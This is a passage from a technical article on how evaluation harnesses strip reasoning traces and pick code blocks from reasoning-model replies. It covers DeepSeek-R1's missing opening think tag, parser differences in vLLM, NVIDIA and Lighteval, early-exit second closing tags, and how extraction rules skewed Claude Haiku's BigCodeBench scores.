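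More reasoning doesn't consistently make formatting worse. GPT-5's format rate rose from 86.7% at low effort to 91.6% at high effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 93.3% without thinking to 97.8% with it. Qwen3 32B's rate fell in Aider's tests, from 94.2% without thinking to 83.6% with it. But the thinking run used different hosts, and 12 of its exercises exhausted the context window, compared with three in the run without thinking.

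A high format rate in one edit format is also weak evidence of a high rate in another. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) tested 16 models with three edit tools on small bugs planted in the code of React, a JavaScript library. Grok 4 had complied with Aider's "diff" format in 97.3% of exercises, but its failure rate was 50.7% with the patch format that OpenAI designed for its coding agent Codex. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with the worst tool and 68.3% with the best. The winning tool labels each line of the file with a short tag, so the model can refer to the tag instead of reproducing the old text.

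A smaller test found no consistent advantage for these tags. In *Hashline vs Replace*, nwyin ran three models on 20 tasks in each of three languages and examined 20 edits that failed because the text to be replaced wasn't in the file. In about 11, the model had invented the text it quoted. About eight others included line numbers in the quotation, which a more tolerant parser could have removed, and one had a stray space at the end of a line. No parser could have corrected the invented quotations, so at least half of these failures were the model's own errors.

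OpenAI now trains its models to use its patch format. In February 2026, Epoch AI added the patch tool to its harness for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, but only for OpenAI models released after GPT-5.1, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

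## DeepSeek-R1's missing opening tag and the removal of reasoning text

Gauthier's parsers for discarding QwQ's thinking had to find where the thinking ended. Many later reasoning models mark that point with a closing think tag, so a simple rule is to delete everything from the opening tag to the closing one. In early 2025 this rule stopped working on DeepSeek-R1, the open reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January, because R1's replies no longer contained an opening tag.

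### How the opening tag moved into the prompt

A chat model continues a single piece of text, as Codex did. A *chat template*, a small formatting program that comes with the model, turns the messages of a conversation into that text. It puts a marker before each message to show who wrote it. After the last message, it adds the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there. The serving software returns only the text the model wrote.

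R1 originally wrote both think tags itself. For some queries it put only an empty line between them and then answered without reasoning. msr2000, who edited DeepSeek's usage notes for the model, warned that this could hurt performance and recommended forcing every reply to begin with the opening tag. DeepSeek also changed the chat template to add the opening tag right after the marker for the model's turn.

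From then on, the prompt included the opening tag, so R1's replies started inside the reasoning trace and contained only the closing tag. In *Adding ‹think›\n after chat template will cause vllm to not return reasoning_content*, kebeliu reported that vLLM then returned `null` instead of the trace because it couldn't find the opening tag. Another user suggested adding the tag back to the start of each reply before processing it.

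Mixtral scored zero in the translation study because the extraction code treated the prompt's opening fence as part of the reply. With R1, the harness searches only the reply, but the opening tag it needs is in the prompt.

DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 no longer needs a forced opening tag to make it reason, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*. By then, however, other developers were using templates that also forced an opening tag.

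### Why a matched-pair search removes nothing

A harness can remove reasoning traces with a regular expression that matches the opening tag, the closing tag and any text between them. R1's replies lack the opening tag, so the expression finds no match. Python's substitution function then returns the reply unchanged without raising an error, and the whole trace goes to the extractor.

In this invented reply to the `sum_even` problem, the model put each function in its own fenced Python block. The listing leaves out the fences.

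```text
A first attempt:

def sum_even(nums):
    return sum(nums)

No, this adds the odd numbers too. I need a filter.
(closing tag)
def sum_even(nums):
    return sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)
```

An extractor that takes the first fenced block picks the abandoned draft. The draft is valid Python, so it runs, but it returns 3 instead of 2 for the list `[1, 2]` and fails with an `AssertionError`. A model that couldn't solve the problem would typically fail the same way, so the error in the log doesn't distinguish an extractor fault from a lack of capability. An extractor that takes the last block would have found the correct function.

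In Open R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce R1, the missing tag first looked like a fault in the models. During training, the project gave models a *format reward*, a score for putting their reasoning between think tags. Qwen and Llama models learned the format almost immediately, but the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs didn't seem to learn it at all. In February 2025, lewtun's *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward* traced the problem to the chat template. The reward function looked for both think tags in the model's reply, but the template had put the opening tag in the prompt. The function also required separate answer tags, which these models don't normally write.

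Others in the discussion suggested adding the opening tag to each reply before running the search. One also said DeepSeek had a reason to keep the tag in the template, because without it the smaller models tend to revert to the format of the chat models DeepSeek started from.

### The same fault in QwQ-32B and GLM-4.7

The finished QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025, had the same kind of template. A user, xldistance, complained in *When will you fix the model replies missing‹/think›\n start tags* that a chat interface could no longer collapse the model's thinking. Some users deleted the tag from the template so that QwQ would write it again, though it might then sometimes skip its reasoning. Others used vLLM's parser for R1, which worked for one user with vLLM 0.7.3 but not for another with 0.7.2.

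Developers now document this behaviour. Qwen's model card for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model from July 2025, explains that the template adds the opening tag and that a reply with only a closing tag is "normal".

Even so, the fault returned in late December 2025 with GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A post on vLLM's forum, *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?*, includes the model's complete reply to "Hello, how are you?". The `content` field, which should hold only the final answer, contains a six-step plan comparing three possible greetings, followed by the closing tag and the greeting, while the `reasoning` field is `null`.

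vLLM's parser for GLM models applied the matched-pair rule: if either tag was missing, it returned the entire reply as content. An automated answer on the forum called this a problem with the model or its template. chaunceyjiang (2026), in *[Frontend] Support GLM-4.5 / GLM-4.7 with enable_thinking*, disagreed and blamed "an incorrect implementation of the GLM45 reasoning parser". vLLM adopted chaunceyjiang's fix on 6 January 2026. An evaluator who ran GLM-4.7 with the old parser would have received traces in the content field, even though the parser was switched on and was the one meant for GLM models.

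Newer DeepSeek models may need a different rule. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its serving software Dynamo, the parser for DeepSeek R1, V3.1 and V3.2 treats a reply as reasoning from the first token, as does the parser for Kimi K2.5. The parser for DeepSeek V4 requires an opening tag.

### Three removal rules on four replies

NVIDIA's evaluation harness, NeMo Evaluator, avoids the problem by ignoring the opening tag. The following line, with simplified variable names, comes from NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_evaluator.adapters.interceptors.reasoning_interceptor* (2025):

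```python
re.sub(r".*?" + re.escape(closing_tag), "", reply, flags=re.DOTALL).strip("\n")
```

The pattern `.*?` matches any text, but as little as possible, and `DOTALL` lets the match span several lines. The match therefore starts at the beginning of the reply and ends with the closing tag, whether or not the reply has an opening tag. If a reply has several closing tags, the substitution deletes everything up to the last one.

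vLLM's parser for R1, which does its work before the harness sees the reply, splits the text into the reasoning and content fields at the first closing tag. If there is no closing tag, the parser treats the whole reply as reasoning and leaves the content empty. A comment in the source code cites DeepSeek's template change as the reason: since R1 no longer writes an opening tag, the parser assumes that every reply starts with reasoning.

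The table shows what each method would pass to the extractor. NVIDIA's rule is shown with its default setting.

| Reply | Matched-pair rule | NVIDIA's closing-tag rule | vLLM's R1 parser (content field) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tags, then an answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Closing tag only, then an answer | Trace and answer | Answer | Answer |
| Opening tag, trace never closed | Unfinished trace | Unfinished trace | Nothing |
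| No tags | Whole reply | Whole reply | Nothing |

A reply without tags could be a complete answer from a model that didn't reason, or a trace from R1 that hit the token limit before the closing tag. A rule that checks only for tags must treat both the same way. The matched-pair and closing-tag rules keep both, so they pass on the unfinished trace as if it were an answer. vLLM's R1 parser treats both as reasoning, so it discards the complete answer.

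By default, NVIDIA's harness leaves a reply unchanged if the closing tag is missing. If the `include_if_not_finished` setting is turned off, the harness replaces the reply with an empty string, even when it is a complete answer without tags. Turning the setting off is therefore safe only if the model always reasons before answering.

The filter in Langertha, a Perl library for working with language models, deletes matched pairs of tags and the text between them, everything before a lone closing tag, and everything after an opening tag that the model never closed. It leaves replies without tags alone. This gives the right result in all four rows if the last reply is a complete answer, but the filter doesn't remove an unfinished R1 trace without tags.

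Even the instructions for a single model can lead to different results when the closing tag is missing. The sample code on Qwen's model card splits the output at the last closing tag and, if there is none, treats everything as the answer. vLLM's R1 parser, which the same card recommends for serving the model, treats output without a closing tag as reasoning. If the model runs out of tokens while thinking, the sample code returns the unfinished reasoning as the answer, while the server returns no answer.

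vLLM's general-purpose parser can also give different results depending on how the harness requests the reply. If the reply arrives in one piece, vLLM's code treats text without tags as reasoning. If it arrives bit by bit, known as *streaming*, the same parser treats that text as content. It also sends R1's trace to the content field in this mode, since there is no opening tag, although parsers for particular models can override this behaviour.

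Renaming a field can also cause errors. vLLM renamed `reasoning_content` to `reasoning`, but NVIDIA's 2025 code looks for the old name. The GLM-4.7 reply contained both names, which avoids the problem. If a server sent only the new one, NVIDIA's harness would find no tags in the answer and treat it as a reply without reasoning. By default it would still pass the answer on, but with `include_if_not_finished` off, it would delete a finished answer that the server had already correctly separated from the reasoning.

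### When the token limit cuts off the trace

The token limit has to cover both the trace and the final answer, as NVIDIA notes in *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, so a limit that is ample for the code alone can be far too low. On the model card for its July 2025 model, Qwen recommends allowing up to 81,920 tokens for hard mathematics and programming benchmarks. The sample code on that card allows 32,768, so an evaluator who copied it would give the model less than half the recommended length.

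A model can need a long reasoning trace even when its answer is short. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, needed more than 32,000 tokens for a proper evaluation on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test from Epoch AI's comparison of hosting companies. Each answer on that test is a single letter. Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras had token limits below what the model needed. Epoch AI excluded such hosts from the evaluation instead of publishing scores that the limit would have lowered.

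Raising the token limit in the request doesn't always help, since some hosts in that comparison cut replies short anyway. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut them off at a lower limit they didn't advertise, and AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through the intermediary OpenRouter) cut them off before any limit was reached. Occasionally a model repeated part of its reply until it ran out of tokens, and a higher limit would then only have produced more repetition.

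The removal rule determines what the extractor receives from an unfinished reply. An empty answer usually fails the tests, but NVIDIA warns that some benchmarks can't handle one and may raise an error. If the extractor receives the unfinished trace, it may find a draft function and run it. Most drafts will probably fail, which can lower the score, but a correct one would pass and raise it, even though the model never gave that solution as its final answer.

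Checking the `finish_reason" field is a more reliable way to detect truncation. Chat APIs modelled on OpenAI's return this field with each reply. Its value is "stop" if the model ended the reply itself, as in the GLM-4.7 example, and "length" if it hit the token limit. Unlike the removal rules, this check can distinguish a complete answer without tags from an unfinished R1 trace, but it may miss replies that a host cut off for some other reason.

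vLLM can also stop the reasoning before it uses up the whole allowance. The operator sets a *thinking budget*, and when the trace reaches it, vLLM inserts the closing tag so that the model has to start its answer. The inserted text can include a transition, such as a sentence announcing that the model must now give its solution. This makes an empty answer less likely, but it also changes what the benchmark measures, because the model has to answer from incomplete reasoning. A wrong program written after such an interruption doesn't show that the model would have failed with more tokens.

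### Removal options in evaluation harnesses

Two widely used harnesses added trace removal in the summer of 2025, about half a year after R1's release. EleutherAI added an option called `think_end_token` to its *Language Model Evaluation Harness* in July. The evaluator supplies the closing tag, and the harness strips the reasoning trace. The option doesn't require an opening tag, so R1's template shouldn't be a problem. The announcement lists the option for three ways of running a model on one's own hardware, but not for models behind a commercial interface. For closed chat models, EleutherAI advises running about ten examples first and reading the outputs to check that answer extraction works.

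Hugging Face's Lighteval followed on 4 August with `--remove-reasoning-tags` and a second option for specifying unusual tags, such as those of Mistral's Magistral. According to Lighteval's *Added post processing (for reasoning tokens) to pipeline* (2025), removal was on by default for most ways of running a model but off for vLLM. Two evaluators using Lighteval's default options with the same model and benchmark could therefore score different text if only one of them used vLLM. The tags must be specified as opening and closing pairs. If the removal code also needs to find both tags in the reply, it would leave R1's reasoning in place when the opening tag is missing.

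NVIDIA's harness also counts how many replies started reasoning, how many finished reasoning, and how many stopped before the closing tag. According to NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces*, the token limit was high enough if the first two counts match. In NVIDIA's published example, 2,860 of 3,672 replies contained reasoning, and all of those finished it.

The word counts in this example support the figures. The original replies contained 705,555 words, with 561,696 in the traces and 140,999 in the remaining text. The other 2,860 words are presumably the closing tags, since there is exactly one for each finished trace. This match also suggests that no reply had a second closing tag with text between the two, because the harness would have deleted that text without counting it as part of the trace.

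But the check can miss truncation in models like R1. The harness recognises an unfinished trace by its opening tag. If the template put that tag in the prompt and the model never reached the closing tag, the reply contains neither tag, and the harness records it as a reply without reasoning. The counts of started and finished traces would still match even if the token limit had cut off hundreds of replies.

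Matching counts alone therefore don't rule out truncation among the other 812 replies in NVIDIA's example. The longest reply in the run, at 863 words, was one of those 812, since it lost no words in processing. It was probably a direct answer rather than truncated reasoning, because 863 words is far below the 32,768 tokens that NVIDIA's sample configuration allows for tasks with reasoning. With an R1-style template, an evaluator should still check how many replies appear to contain no reasoning, since a large number is a warning sign if the model is supposed to reason every time.

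### How much removal changes the score

The best available comparison uses benchmarks that don't involve code. clefourrier (2025), who developed Lighteval's option for removing reasoning text, tested it on two small Qwen3 models, and the effect depended heavily on the benchmark. IFEval checks whether a reply follows instructions that a program can verify, such as those on length or format. AIME24 consists of competition mathematics problems with numerical answers. The reference scores are the ones clefourrier listed for comparison, and all figures are percentages.

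| Model | Benchmark | Trace left in | Trace removed | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | IFEval | 32.9 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | IFEval | 35.3 | 68.4 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AIME24 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME24 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 48.3 |

Removing the trace raised the IFEval scores by 26 and 33 points, bringing them close to the reference scores, but barely changed the AIME24 scores. This makes sense because IFEval applies its rules to the whole text, so a long trace can push a response over a length limit that the final answer alone would meet. For AIME24, the harness only has to find a number, which it can often do with the trace still there.

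Leaving the reasoning trace in also obscured most of the difference between the two models. The larger model's lead on IFEval was 2.4 points with the trace included, little more than the standard error of either score, but almost ten points once the trace was removed.

A third run, meant to have reasoning off, may show another way traces can affect a score. The 0.6B model scored 32.4% on IFEval and 10.7% on AIME24, almost the same as with the trace left in and far from the reference scores without reasoning, 54.5% and 3.4%. clefourrier thought the mismatch was unrelated to the removal option. However, the command used `/nothink`, while Qwen3's switch is `/no_think`. The model probably kept reasoning, and the traces would have stayed in the text because Lighteval left removal off by default for vLLM.

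No one appears to have published coding benchmark scores with and without trace removal while keeping everything else the same. Arimbur's comparison of Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off doesn't isolate the effect of trace removal, because turning thinking off changes the code the model writes, and Arimbur's extractor was already deleting traces.

How much a leftover reasoning trace affects a coding benchmark should depend mainly on the extractor. If the extractor takes the first code block or the whole reply, the losses could be as large as those on IFEval. If it takes the last block, they could be as small as on AIME24, at least for replies that finish. An evaluator could measure this without generating new replies by running the same saved replies through the extractor with and without the traces. During the review of clefourrier's change, lewtun asked Lighteval to save both versions of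 each reply so that evaluators could tell whether an unfinished trace had caused a poor score.

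## Reasoning that continues after the closing tag

The rules for removing reasoning traces treat whatever follows the closing tag as the final answer. But vLLM's thinking budget and similar controls insert that tag while the model is still reasoning, and the model may continue. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the tag early to save tokens and found that models often kept reasoning where the answer should have been, and later wrote a second closing tag.

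### How often a second tag appears

Koh and colleagues tested four open reasoning models: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-14B, and two models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, R1-Distill-14B and R1-Distill-1.5B. They used 2,087 questions from four mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024) and the science test GPQA-Diamond.

Koh and colleagues used two existing early-exit methods, DEER and DynaSoR, to decide where to stop the reasoning trace. Both interrupt the trace to get a trial answer from the model. DEER does this when the model writes "Wait", and ends the trace if the model's confidence in the trial answer exceeds 0.95. DynaSoR does it every 256 tokens and ends the trace once three trial answers in a row agree. When either method ended the trace, or the trace reached its token limit, the researchers inserted the closing tag and let the model write its final answer.

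The table shows the share of replies with a second closing tag, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |

Rates varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. With DEER, QwQ's rate was 9.6% on GSM8K, which has easy problems, and 57.5% on AMC. Model size can't fully explain the differences between models, since the two 14B models behaved very differently.

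Whether the model ended the trace itself seems to matter most. Koh and colleagues broke down the MATH-500 results for R1-Distill-14B with DEER by type of exit, and found no second tags when the model had closed its own trace. When DEER had cut off at least 90% of the reasoning, the rate was about 40%. In separate runs without early exits, all four models averaged 0.0%. A benchmark run that lets the model finish thinking should therefore rarely have this problem, but one with a thinking budget might. When R1-Distill-14B ran out of its thinking budget, it wrote a second tag in 13.4% of replies with DEER and 17.7% with DynaSoR, again averaged over the benchmarks.

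The text before the second tag looked like continued reasoning. In the affected MATH-500 replies from R1-Distill-14B with DEER, it had a median of 836 tokens and three "Wait"s, compared with 405 tokens and zero "Wait"s after the tag. Across the benchmarks, the continuation tended to be longer when the early exit had removed more reasoning.

Counting second tags misses some of these continuations. With DEER, 219 of R1-Distill-14B's answers contained "Wait", but only 165 of them had a second tag. Of the rest, 41 hit the token limit before producing one, and 13 ended normally without one.

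### Was the extra reasoning useful?

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models gave the inserted tag too little weight. When a model generates a token, it computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into *attention weights*, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Koh and colleagues added a constant α to the score *s* of the inserted tag, at position *I*, for every later position *i*:

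$$\tilde{s}_{i,I} = s_{i,I} + \alpha$$

For R1-Distill-14B they used α = 4, which multiplies the tag's weight relative to any other token by *e*⁴, or about 55. They kept the reasoning trace and regenerated only the answer. With DEER, the average rate of second tags fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Boosting the token just before the tag had the opposite effect, so boosting just any nearby token would not produce this result.

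The intervention helped some replies and harmed others. These are the results for R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500 with DEER:

| Behaviour without the boost | Replies | Accuracy without boost | Accuracy with boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a second tag | 99 | 91.9% | 79.8% |
| Wrote no second tag | 401 | 86.3% | 89.5% |

The first group lost 12 correct answers and the second gained 13, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The drop in the first group suggests that the continued reasoning had helped the model reach correct answers. Koh and colleagues think it partly made up for the reasoning that the early exit had removed. But lost reasoning may not explain the whole drop, because in at least one reply the boost left the model repeating "Wait, let me continue" until it ran out of tokens.

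The boost did less for QwQ, whose rate with DEER fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. Koh and colleagues suspect that QwQ learned in training to write second tags. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), who introduced DEER in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, had already noticed that an inserted tag didn't reliably stop QwQ, and guessed that its training rewards for format were responsible.

### Cutting at the first tag or the last

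Koh and colleagues didn't test code, so applying their findings to coding benchmarks is an inference. Their extractor took the last boxed answer in the reply, which works well when a model revises its answer. On a coding benchmark, the result depends on where the harness cuts the reply and which code block the extractor then takes.

In this invented reply to the `sum_even` problem, the harness ended the trace early. Each function is in its own fenced Python block, but the listing omits the fences.

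```text
(unfinished trace)
(closing tag inserted by the harness)
def sum_even(nums):
    return sum(nums[::2])

Wait, this adds every second item, not the even numbers.
(closing tag written by the model)
def sum_even(nums):
    return sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)
```

If the harness keeps everything after the first closing tag, the extractor receives both functions and the sentence between them. An extractor that takes the first block selects the draft, which fails because it returns 1 instead of 2 for the list `[1, 2]`. One that takes the last block selects the correct function. If the harness keeps only the text after the last closing tag, only the correct function is left, and either extractor selects it.

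Cutting at the last tag isn't always better, though. The table compares the two cuts on this reply and two variations.

| What follows the inserted tag | Cut at the first tag | Cut at the last tag |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, doubts, second tag, corrected function | Draft, doubts and corrected function | Corrected function |
| Correct function, a check, second tag, "The function above is correct." | Correct function and remarks | The remark, with no code |
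| Draft, doubts, token limit | Draft and doubts | Draft and doubts |

In the second row, cutting at the last tag throws away a working program. The mathematics results suggest this may be uncommon, because 93% of the affected MATH-500 replies from R1-Distill-14B with DEER ended with a boxed answer after the second tag, usually after giving one before it too. But repeating a program can take hundreds of tokens, while repeating a number takes only a few, so models may repeat their answers less often with code.

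vLLM's basic parser cuts the reply at the first closing tag, while NVIDIA's harness and *ThinkParser*, from the Verifiers library for scoring model replies, cut at the last. An evaluator who combines vLLM with NVIDIA's harness applies both cuts, because the harness searches the text that vLLM has left in the content field.

Streaming can prevent the harness from cutting the reply at a second closing tag. vLLM's basic parser drops any closing tag that arrives by itself, even if the reply already had one. The text on both sides of the dropped tag stays in the answer, but the harness no longer has a marker for where the extra reasoning ended.

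The result also depends on how the harness inserts the tag. If it sends the unfinished trace and the tag back to the model as the start of a new request, the reply may contain only what the model wrote afterwards. The first closing tag in the reply is then the model's own, and both cuts give the same result. If the model answers without writing another tag, Verifiers' parser returns an empty string, so a correct program would score zero.

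### Forced stops on coding tasks

Forced stops are appealing on coding benchmarks because a long trace can leave no tokens for the program. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) examines this failure. The best available evidence on how forced stops affect coding scores comes from Yang and colleagues' tests of DEER on R1-Distill-14B, one of the models that often wrote second tags in Koh and colleagues' study. DEER shortened the output by more than 60% on two coding benchmarks. Pass@1 rose 4.3 points from 89.0% on HumanEval and fell 0.2 points from 40.9% on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that use many Python libraries.

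If continued reasoning had often led the extractor to the wrong code, these scores should have fallen, unless the early exits improved the code enough to hide the loss. Yang and colleagues didn't report how many coding replies contained a second tag, so smaller losses are still possible.

Other studies try to make the model write code immediately after the forced stop. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) adds a code fence after the closing tag. The model could then start a new block instead of continuing the one already opened, as Mixtral did in the translation study.

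*Budget Internalization* (2026) inserts the closing tag and some opening words suited to the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, it then allows 1,024 more tokens and looks for a fenced Python block. That limit is enough for many programs, but not if the model keeps thinking. The median continuation in Koh and colleagues' affected MATH-500 replies was 836 tokens, which would leave only 188 for the code. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this kind of failure in mathematics, where a model asked for its final answer sometimes kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens mid-sentence.

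Limiting the answer to a few tokens prevents further reasoning but doesn't work for code. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) allowed only ten tokens after a forced stop, which is enough for a short mathematical answer. It left forced stops out of its coding tests because the limit could cut off the program.

Adding a transition looks more promising. Before the inserted tag, Koh and colleagues tried adding a sentence in which the model announces its final answer. With R1-Distill-14B and DEER, this cut the average rate of second tags from 16.3% to 0.1% and raised accuracy slightly, from 73.3% to 74.6%. Preventing the model from writing a second tag instead lowered accuracy to 69.4% and lengthened the average answer to 2,189 tokens, probably because the model kept reasoning without a way to mark the end.

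### Reasoning with thinking switched off

Turning off a model's thinking mode can also act as a forced stop, but before the reasoning has begun. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen3's chat template does this by putting an empty pair of think tags at the start of the model's turn, after which the model is supposed to answer directly.

Koh and colleagues also ran all four models with empty think tags as a comparison. QwQ wrote another closing tag in 60.3% of its replies. Qwen3-14B wrote none, but its answers averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 when it finished a full trace first. Some of the extra text was probably reasoning written in the answer, where no tag separates it from the solution.

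Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran three Qwen3 models with thinking off on mathematics and science questions. Another language model classified the replies and found reasoning in the visible answer in 92–100% of cases. This is probably less of a problem for extraction than it sounds, since their example prompt asks the model to "reason step by step", and an orderly explanation needn't include abandoned drafts.

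Words such as "wait" and "hmm" are a better sign that a model is revising its reasoning. Wang and colleagues counted 646 such words in Qwen3-8B's answers on MATH-500 with thinking off, and 83,703 with thinking on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode, produced none.

Some evaluators run coding benchmarks with thinking off. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) did so with three newer Qwen models on tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP+ (another set of Python problems) and LiveCodeBench, but didn't measure how much the models reasoned in their answers. According to NVIDIA's *reasoning parsing* page, turning thinking off only changes the chat template, and some models may reason anyway.

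In Arimbur's HumanEval results, Qwen3 32B with thinking off failed only 20 problems at the first attempt, so extraction errors caused at most 20 failures there. Some of the 20 were probably capability errors instead.

The problem could grow if developers train a model further with thinking off. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested three models trained this way on competition mathematics. In the nine trained versions they analysed that had both improved and moved closer to thinking mode, 42% to 79% of the gain depended on that shift. The best versions used words typical of reasoning 58–69% as densely as the original models did with thinking on. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also attributes much of the improvement from such training to leaked thinking. If the same happens with code, an extractor that worked well on the original model could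 fail more often on the trained one and hide part of the improvement.

Choosing a model without a thinking mode doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a non-thinking release, still reasons at length before giving its final answer. This reasoning is part of the ordinary output, so a rule based on think tags removes nothing, and the score depends on which piece of code the extractor selects.

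## Claude Haiku on BigCodeBench: choosing among several code blocks

A reply without a reasoning trace can still contain several fenced code blocks, and the extractor has to choose one. In one group of researchers' tests, the way the harness chose a block made Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, appear to get better at programming as its instructions became harder to read.

### Why typos seemed to help

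To test whether language models behave consistently when prompts contain typos, the researchers wrote software that imitates human typing errors and applied it to BigCodeBench prompts at rates of up to 16%. People make typos at a rate of about 3%, and errors around that rate made little difference to most models. At 16%, accuracy was 9% lower for Opus, Anthropic's larger model, but 22% higher for Haiku.

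Their first idea was that harder-to-read text makes Haiku try harder, much as difficult fonts are supposed to help students remember what they read. They used output tokens as a rough measure of effort. Both Haiku and Opus wrote less as the typo rate rose, which counts against this idea. Extended thinking, Anthropic's name for its reasoning mode, was off in all the experiments, so no hidden reasoning could have made up the difference.

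Typos didn't help small models in general. Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 both improved, but small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families didn't. Haiku's accuracy fell as typos increased on two other benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks).

Haiku's accuracy on BigCodeBench rose with the typo rate because of how the harness extracted code. In the logs, Haiku and Opus often answered a single prompt with several code blocks, and the harness ran only the last one. At higher typo rates, Haiku switched from several blocks to one in about 20% of cases, so the harness began to run solutions that it would previously have skipped. Once the researchers tested every block in each reply, Haiku's accuracy no longer rose with the typo rate.

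Changing only the harness raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%. If 53% of the replies contained a correct solution, the last-block rule had sent only 58% of those solutions to the tests (an *e* of 0.58). This loss occurred even though the replies contained no reasoning traces.

The 22% rise is probably relative to Haiku's original score. If that score was 31%, it would have risen to about 38%. A rise of 22 percentage points would be too large for the switch to single blocks to explain, because the switch affected only about 20% of replies and some of those must have contained wrong code. Opus's 9% drop is also hard to interpret, because Opus often wrote several blocks too and the harness may have missed some of its correct solutions at every typo rate.

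### How harnesses choose a block

The researchers had built their own harness because they couldn't inject typos with the existing ones. Among the existing BigCodeBench harnesses, Inspect Evals takes the first code block, while BigCodeBench's own code takes the longest block that is valid Python. The same replies could therefore receive a different score from each of the three harnesses.

Taking the first block is partly for convenience. *LLMSecCode* (2024), a framework for testing whether models write secure code, asks for the program in a fenced block and extracts the first one, because assembling a program from a more complicated reply would be very hard "without intelligence". If it finds no block, it tests the whole reply to give the model a chance, as does *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*.

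Other evaluators use the last block. An evaluation script in inclusionAI's *AReaL*, an open-source project for training reasoning models, uses LiveCodeBench by default. The script discards blocks below a minimum length and returns the last one that remains. An optional setting also discards blocks that Python can't parse. If no block remains, the script returns nothing, even if the reply contains a correct function without fences.

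*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) also starts with the last block on LiveCodeBench, but it accepts code after an opening fence that the model never closed. It runs the official LiveCodeBench tests on the extracted code. Two evaluators can therefore use the same official tests on different parts of a reply.

A more elaborate extractor comes from Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, which tests whether models can use unfamiliar functions from Python libraries. The model has to fill in the missing lines of a program, and the prompt asks for those lines without an explanation. After removing any reasoning trace, the extractor tries these options in order:

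1. Take the longest block with a Python label that Python can parse.
2. Take the longest block with any label that Python can parse.
3. Try to parse a single block without a closing fence, or the whole reply if it has no fences.
4. If the reply repeats the prompt's instruction to complete the code, start again with the text after the last repetition.

If all of these fail, the harness treats the reply as an empty program. The parsing check keeps most prose out of the tests, but it can also hide the type of error. If a model's only block is missing a bracket, for example, no option yields code, and the harness would run an empty program that never calls the required function. Liu and colleagues file replies without extractable code under "WrongAPISelection", the label for choosing the wrong library function or avoiding the right one. A syntax error or an extraction error could therefore look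 like a gap in the model's knowledge of the library.

This probably happened rarely with the study's main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. When the prompt included full documentation, 33 of its 348 answers to held-out tasks received that label. In about 24 of the 33, the model had written its own version of the function instead of calling it, so at most nine answers, or 2.6% of the tasks, could have contained no usable code. The extractor may still have chosen the wrong block in other answers, and the figure doesn't necessarily apply to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only model in the study that needed extra tokens for a reasoning trace.

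### One reply under five rules

In this invented reply to the `sum_even` problem, the model writes a draft, corrects it and adds a usage example. Each piece of code is in its own fenced Python block, but the listing omits the fences.

```text
A first version:

def sum_even(nums):
    return sum(nums)

That adds the odd numbers too. Here is the corrected function:

def sum_even(nums):
    evens = [n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0]
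    return sum(evens)

You can call it like this:

print(sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]))
```

The rules lead to three different outcomes:

| Rule | Code selected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First block | Draft | `AssertionError` |
| Last block | Usage example | `NameError` |
| Last block that parses | Usage example | `NameError` |
| Longest block that parses | Corrected function | Pass |
| Any block that passes | Corrected function | Pass |

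The usage example is valid Python, so a parsing check doesn't exclude it. It fails because it calls `sum_even` without defining it. A minimum length like the one in AReaL's script could exclude the example and leave the corrected function as the last block, but it might also exclude a very short solution to another problem.

Choosing the longest block works here only because the draft is short. If the model had first written a six-line loop that added the odd numbers, the longest-block rule would have selected the loop, and both BigCodeBench's rule and the first option in NovelAPIBench's extractor would have failed.

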